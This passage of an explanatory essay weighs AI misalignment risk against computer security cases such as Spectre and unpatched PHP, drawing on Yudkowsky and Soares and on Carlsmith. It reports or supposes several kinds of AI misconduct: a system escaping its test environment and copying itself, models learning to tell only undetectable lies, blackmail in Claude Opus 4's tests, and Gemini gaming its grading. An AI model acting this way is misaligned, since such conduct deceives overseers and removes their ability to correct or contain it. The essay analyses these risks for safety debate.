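The browser makers' experience counts against the strictest version of this claim. Mozilla and Google have added strong protections to code that is more than a decade old, though the work is slow and the protections reduce performance somewhat. Spectre fits the warning better, because designers had ignored timing for decades and later defences kept failing. AI developers have so far had some success with late corrections, but only on models weak enough for people to examine and retrain.

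Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like current methods, everyone will die. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the book compares the problem to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers. Engineers can test a probe on the ground but usually can't repair it after launch. Similarly, developers can test an AI while it is weak, but if their methods fail once it is strong enough to overpower people, they won't get another attempt. Yudkowsky had written in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

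If that is right, the security cases are too encouraging, because in all seven people could try again. Nearly all PHP websites survived the two-year delay in fixing PHP's memory problem, and Intel repaired several of its Spectre defences after researchers broke them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. The objection is fair when an argument rests mostly on an analogy. Evidence from computer security can show that capable opponents find faults that ordinary testing misses, but not how likely a superintelligence is to become an opponent. Barnett and colleagues expect the most plausible risks to resemble faults that models already have, such as reward hacking. *IABIED Book Review* tentatively finds the book's case somewhat more convincing than its critics'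 replies.

### Withdrawing a model

When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can replace it for everyone at once, which is a large advantage over most of the people in the security cases. The developer doesn't have to find each copy, unlike the company with 3,000 laptops, some of which its IT staff can't find. A developer can also bring back an older model, limit what the current one may do, or watch its activity with a monitor. PHP's developers could do none of this for servers that other people ran, and chip makers couldn't replace the processors in billions of machines.

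Withdrawing a model costs money, and customers may have built products that depend on it. Harm can also occur before release, during testing or use inside the company. Carlsmith describes a system that breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to an unknown number of computers. The developer could turn off its own copy, but finding the others might be very hard.

Open models are different because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. GLM 5.3, which researchers used to turn Firefox patches into attacks, is an open model. If its developer found a misaligned tendency and released a corrected version, each user would have to decide whether to switch, as with a patch for PHP. Some would never hear of the new version, and others might prefer the old one. Users can also train their copies further, which could undo the correction.

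Faults are also easier to study in an open model, as with the models that the UK's AI Security Institute released from its reward-hacking experiments. With a hosted model, outsiders largely depend on what the developer chooses to test and publish. But a correction is easier to install in a hosted model than in almost any software in the security cases, while an open model resembles the software that organisations often leave unpatched.

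### Carlsmith's argument about deployment

A misaligned model that nobody uses does little harm, unless it escapes. Carlsmith therefore asks why anyone would deploy one. He uses "deploy" to mean moving a model out of testing into a position where it can influence the world. His report concerns capable systems that make plans, understand how the world works and would seek power in ways their developers didn't intend.

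The difficulty of making something safe doesn't by itself lead people to use it while it is dangerous. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying. A developer that couldn't stop its house-cleaning robots from killing cats would have trouble selling them. Accidents are also expensive. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders.

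Carlsmith concludes that the greatest danger comes from systems that are useful and behave well in tests. Developers may believe these systems are safe, or that any misbehaviour will be rare and easy to contain. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines in return for food, but would seize power if they had the chance. In a pandemic, many people would want to give them more influence, even knowing the risk.

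He also stresses that the person who decides may not bear most of the cost. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion. The company's own expected loss is $200 million, so release looks profitable, even though the total expected loss is $5 billion. Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

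The risk also grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each had a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model, and decided independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 65 percent. With two companies it would be 19 percent. Carlsmith cautions that many industries have competition without a collapse in safety, because laws, lawsuits and customers limit how careless a company can be.

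### Detected, uncorrected and deployed

A developer that finds misalignment it cannot correct can withhold the model, restrict it or release it anyway. If the tests miss the misalignment, the developer may release the model in good faith. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with such cases, but the evidence from security is mainly about what people do when they know about a fault.

Carlsmith thinks that early warnings might not be enough even then, because recognising a problem doesn't solve it and a quick remedy may remove only the visible signs. For example, penalising a system for lying might teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems might also give fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what people will notice, so developers could wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

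On Yudkowsky and Soares's website for the book, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* similarly argues that AI companies haven't meaningfully reacted to the warnings they already have. That is too strong as a general claim, since Anthropic did act on the blackmail results, but it is easier to defend for warnings that nobody knows how to act on.

### Chips and unpatched software as evidence

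The chip industry has gone on selling Spectre-affected chips for almost nine years with a known fault that it can't remove. This gives some support to Carlsmith's second step, from an uncorrected fault to deployment. It is weak evidence that companies would also sell something likely to cause great harm, because buyers had no safer chip of similar speed and no attack on a real victim is known.

Most unpatched software is similar. Suppose a flaw has a 1.4 percent chance of being one that attackers use, a company has a one in ten chance of being attacked if they do, and a successful attack would cost it $1 million. The expected loss is $1,400, so the company could sensibly put off a patch that would cost $5,000 in lost work. Yudkowsky's own security expert accepts this reasoning, saying that for software that can't destroy anything important when it fails, fixing bugs as they appear is probably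 a better use of limited resources.

The flaws in the KEV catalogue are stronger evidence, because attackers have already used them and organisations still left most of them at least partly unfixed. But staff couldn't find some of the unpatched computers, so they didn't deliberately accept the risk of leaving those unpatched. An AI developer would find it much harder to overlook a model it runs itself.

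People do hold back useful systems when they expect serious harm. When the danger from PHP2Shell became urgent, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline within hours. Anthropic likewise withheld Mythos Preview from the public and later paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. But a website needs to stay offline only until the patch arrives, whereas a developer with no known correction might have to withhold its model indefinitely while competitors released theirs.

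People have accepted much greater harm in other cases. Carlsmith cites climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the problem in the 1980s, yet emissions continued. He admits that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which should make companies more careful. Yudkowsky and Soares's website cites OceanGate, whose submersible Titan imploded in 2023, killing the company's co-founder Stockton Rush and four others. Rush presumably thought the vessel was safe enough, so his death suggests that people can seriously misjudge a risk even when their own lives are at stake.

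AI companies already release models with known misbehaviour. Anthropic sold Claude Opus 4 despite the blackmail results, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon although it had occasionally tried to game its grading. These releases are closer to Carlsmith's concern than the release of any chip, because the same companies will decide whether to release later models. But these companies also expected limited harm, and they had other safeguards.

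Chip makers could judge Spectre's harm fairly well, since it only lets attackers read data. But the harm a misaligned model can do grows with its abilities and with the access people give it. Based on years without a disaster, a company could reason as the chip makers did and release a model for which that reasoning no longer holds.
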